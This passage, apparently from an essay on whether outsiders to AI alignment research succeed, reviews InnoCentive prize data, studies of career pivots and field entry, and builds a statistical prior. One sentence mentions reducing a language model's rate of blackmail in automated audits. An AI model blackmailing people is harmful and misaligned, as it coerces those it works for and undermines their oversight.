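| Submitted and answered the survey | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 32 of 288 (11.1%) | 1.97 |

The study's finding that women were significantly more likely to win holds for those who answered the survey. The advantage is smaller among all entrants, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.8, and disappears among everyone who looked at a problem. Women entered less often, perhaps because they waited until they were confident of a solution.

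The pattern is similar for scientific interests. Among people who opened a problem, about 9% of those whose stated interests matched its discipline submitted something, compared with 7% of the rest. Among survey respondents who submitted, a match made no detectable difference to whether they won. So people who opened a problem that matched their interests were probably slightly more likely to win.

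Jeppesen and Lakhani tried to correct for people's decisions about whether to enter, but their model of that decision appears to count only the 320 survey respondents as having submitted, although 993 people did. It therefore mixes the decision to enter with the decision to answer the survey. Nearly two thirds of winners answered it, but only 30% of other entrants did.

The main weakness is the choice of problems. Suppose a firm's chemists can solve 80 of 100 problems, and outside physicists can solve 30% of any set they are given. If the firm publishes only the 20 problems its chemists could not solve, the physicists will solve 6 of them. They will look better than the chemists, who solved none of those 20, even though the chemists solve far more problems overall. Judging physicists only on the hard parts of alignment could mislead in the same way if "hard" meant whatever machine-learning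 specialists have not yet solved.

### Researchers who change field

Winning a prize takes a few weeks of spare time, while moving into alignment usually means changing careers. The best-known recent study of such moves is "The pivot penalty in research" (2025), by Hill and colleagues. It covers established scientists and defines an outsider as someone who has moved from one research community to another. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hill and colleagues found that such researchers publish less successfully and are cited less. They support the explanation that researchers leave behind expertise, a reputation and professional contacts that were worth most in the old community. The finding is a limited guide to outsiders' potential, because a physicist who has just graduated has much less reputation to lose than one who has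 spent twenty years building it.

Xiang and colleagues therefore looked at people near the start of their careers. They analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. Outsiders, or pivoters, were applicants whose previous degree was in a different field from the doctorate, and they submitted 38.5% of the applications. The researchers measured how far each applicant was moving by how much the vocabulary of published abstracts differed between the two fields.

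This design has two denominators, applicants and enrolled students. Among applicants with similar grades and other qualifications, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Among enrolled students, the average pivoter's graduation rate at any given time was 10.7% lower, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. If the rate were constant, a doctorate that took most students five years would take a pivoter about 5.6 years.

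Pivoters who enrolled published about as much as other students and received about as many citations. They were not reliably more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort. One of the three measures of pivoting was marginally associated with being in the top fifth for publications, but this association did not appear with the other two.

In the admission figures, the estimated penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who had published in the new field. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the other two. A referee may vouch for skills that the applicant's degree doesn't show, or having one may indicate that the applicant has already worked in the field. Either explanation would support letting outsiders work with an established alignment researcher before judging them.

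The study covers only one university, and its measure of distance produces some odd results. For example, the most common move among the largest pivots is from physics to astronomy and astrophysics, which few physicists would consider leaving their field. The study also measures early outcomes. A student can rank in the top fifth of a cohort without having had a lasting idea, since even a cohort of five has one student in its top fifth.

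### Who enters a field, and from how far away

Outsiders may also perform poorly, or stay away, because of how a field treats them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying what happened after eminent life scientists died young. The scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, while non-collaborators published more, drew on different earlier research, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. In the working-paper version, which covered 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators' articles rose by 8.6%.

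The timing is strong evidence that established leaders affect who enters their fields. A premature death is nearly unrelated to other developments in the field, so the same outsiders probably would not have arrived that year anyway. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that intellectual, social and resource barriers all keep people out, and that outsiders enter only the subfields where they expect a less hostile reception.

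The study is weaker evidence about training. Its outsiders had not collaborated with the star, but many could be life scientists with much the same education. The denominator is published articles, so anyone who tried to enter the field and published nothing is missing. The study does suggest that a success rate measured while a few people dominate a field describes only the outsiders who were willing to join then, and others might have done better or worse.

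*Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) measures distance more directly, and separates three things that people often group together as interdisciplinarity. Career novelty is high when a scientist has published in an unusual combination of fields. Team novelty is high when a team's members have such a combination between them. Expedition novelty is the distance between the authors' backgrounds and the audience of the journal or conference where they publish. Ines, the invented researcher trained in physics, neuroscience and machine learning, has high career novelty. A group of physicists presenting at a machine-learning conference would have high expedition novelty, even if they all had the same degree.

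The study measures how unusual a career or team is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the combination's probability. In base 2, a combination with a one-in-eight probability scores 3, and one with a one-in-1,024 probability scores 10. The study found that most unpredictable successes came from scientists in one domain solving problems in a distant one, not necessarily from interdisciplinary careers or mixed teams.

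This is encouraging for a programme that brings physicists to alignment problems, but the figure is a share of the successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts, including those that no journal accepted.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that teams with more generalists, people who move between fields during their careers, produced more innovative work, even after allowing for how many fields the work drew on. But papers that cited more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive. The study suggests that the benefit may come partly from individuals moving between fields, which a team of specialists from several fields would not reproduce.

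These two studies support choosing different people, but neither supports choosing a cohort simply for its breadth. The InnoCentive data don't support it either, since in Jeppesen and Lakhani's full model, entrants with fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win. The best entrants there may have been specialists from distant fields.

The research closest to alignment in subject matter is the least useful for estimating success rates. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) examines insiders and outsiders in research on large language models, and reviews earlier work in which insiders tended to make incremental improvements while outsiders tried to overturn existing approaches. In one of the studies it reviews, each group produced more novel solutions for fields other than its own. But novelty is easier to achieve than success, and a proposal can be highly original because people in the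 field already know why it fails and so don't propose it.

### Why the results differ

The studies ask different questions, so a reader can't settle the matter by counting how many favour outsiders.

| Study | Outsider | Success | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | Solver far from own expertise | Winning a prize | People who submitted a solution |
| Hill and colleagues | Researcher moving to a new community | Publication and citations | Work by established researchers |
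| Xiang and colleagues | Applicant from another degree subject | Admission, graduation, early papers | Applications, then enrolled students |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Non-collaborator of a dead star | Highly cited article | Published articles |
| *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* | Authors far from their audience | Surprising, influential work | Published work |

A group can do worse on average and still achieve rare successes more often. In an invented example, the quality of insiders' work follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outsiders have a lower mean, −0.2, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If an influential idea requires a score of at least 2.5, 0.6% of insiders and 1.9% of outsiders produce one, so outsiders succeed about three times as often. The cutoff for the insiders' top fifth is much lower, and 21% of outsiders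 pass it, compared with 20% of insiders. A study like that of Xiang and colleagues would find outsiders slightly worse on average and about equally likely to reach the top fifth, but would miss the threefold difference among the very best.

That example shows only that the results are compatible, and is no evidence that outsiders in alignment vary more. Simonton's study of the careers of ten distinguished psychologists also gives some evidence against treating great ideas as separate from ordinary output. It supports a model in which each publication has a constant chance of becoming a major one. If that holds more widely, outsiders who publish less because they are still learning the field will also have fewer influential ideas. But ten award winners are a very narrow sample.

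The length of the task also matters. An InnoCentive problem came with a written test for success, and a firm needed only one good answer. Problems attracted an average of 9.9 submissions each, about 1,640 in total. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on a solution and losers 33. If the survey's averages hold for all entrants, they spent about 61,000 hours (some 30 person-years) to solve 49 problems, and 86% of that time went into losing submissions. The firms didn't pay for those hours, but a funder who pays fellows' salaries pays for unsuccessful work too, and so should care much more about the average result.

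Volunteers also choose problems that suit what they already know. Nearly three quarters of InnoCentive's winners based their submissions at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's. A crystallographer can enter only the contests whose problems they recognise. A crystallographer who changes careers to work on alignment has to find useful work every year, even when their crystallography doesn't help.

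How the work was judged could also explain some of the differences, since the firms didn't know who had solved their problems but scientists choose whom to cite. If reviewers dislike work that crosses fields, outsiders' lower impact would partly reflect prejudice. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* found only modest associations between interdisciplinarity and how journals and reviewers judged papers. Whether these associations were positive or negative depended on whether a paper's topic or the knowledge it drew on crossed fields, though journals that call themselves interdisciplinary favoured both kinds of crossing. Bias of this size is unlikely to hide a large advantage for outsiders, at least in papers that reached a reviewer.

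### A starting expectation for alignment

None of these studies measures influential ideas per researcher, so none supplies a rate ratio that can be applied directly to alignment. In the studies that counted both successes and failures, the differences between outsiders and insiders were mostly modest and went in both directions, so a reasonable starting guess is that the ratio for alignment is about 1, with a 95% chance of lying between 0.5 and 2. The width of that range is a judgment, and someone who thinks alignment is very unlike other sciences would have reason to widen it.

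Such a guess changes how much a short list of ideas should persuade anyone. Take again the invented list on which outsiders wrote 8 of 20 ideas, with a survey of 125 researchers putting them at 20% of the field. The measured ratio was 2.67, and its logarithm had a standard error of 0.51. The starting guess has a logarithm of 0 and a standard error of 0.35. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives

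(0.98/0.51² + 0/0.35²) ÷ (1/0.51² + 1/0.35²) = 0.32,

which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The list still favours outsiders, but only half as strongly as the raw figure, because most of the information comes from the starting guess.

Newcomers to alignment may face a smaller penalty than newcomers to older sciences, because a young field has less specialised knowledge to learn and fewer people with long-established reputations. But much alignment work now uses machine learning, where insiders have a long head start. A mathematician may therefore face a smaller penalty when joining a theory group than when joining a team that trains language models.

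Rapid change both helps and hurts outsiders. Experience with the models of 2023 quickly becomes less useful, which narrows the gap between a machine-learning specialist and a physicist who arrives in 2026. But a physicist who needs an extra half-year to become productive may find that the question has changed or somebody has answered it.

Alignment also has fewer problems that would suit a prize. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that a contest needs a clearly stated problem and an agreed test for a solution. Lowering a model's rate of blackmail in automated audits comes close to meeting both requirements, and a firm could offer that problem to outsiders at little risk. Researchers disagree about what would count as progress on the problems Wentworth considers central, so those problems don't come close to meeting the requirements.

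Few people work in AI alignment, which limits how far the field can rely on rare successes. InnoCentive could offer a problem to tens of thousands of scientists and wait for one whose knowledge happened to fit, but a fellowship might have only 20 places. If each fellow had the same 6% chance of success as someone who submitted a solution to InnoCentive, a cohort would produce 1.2 successes on average. About 29% of cohorts would produce none, so even a good programme could go two summers without a success.
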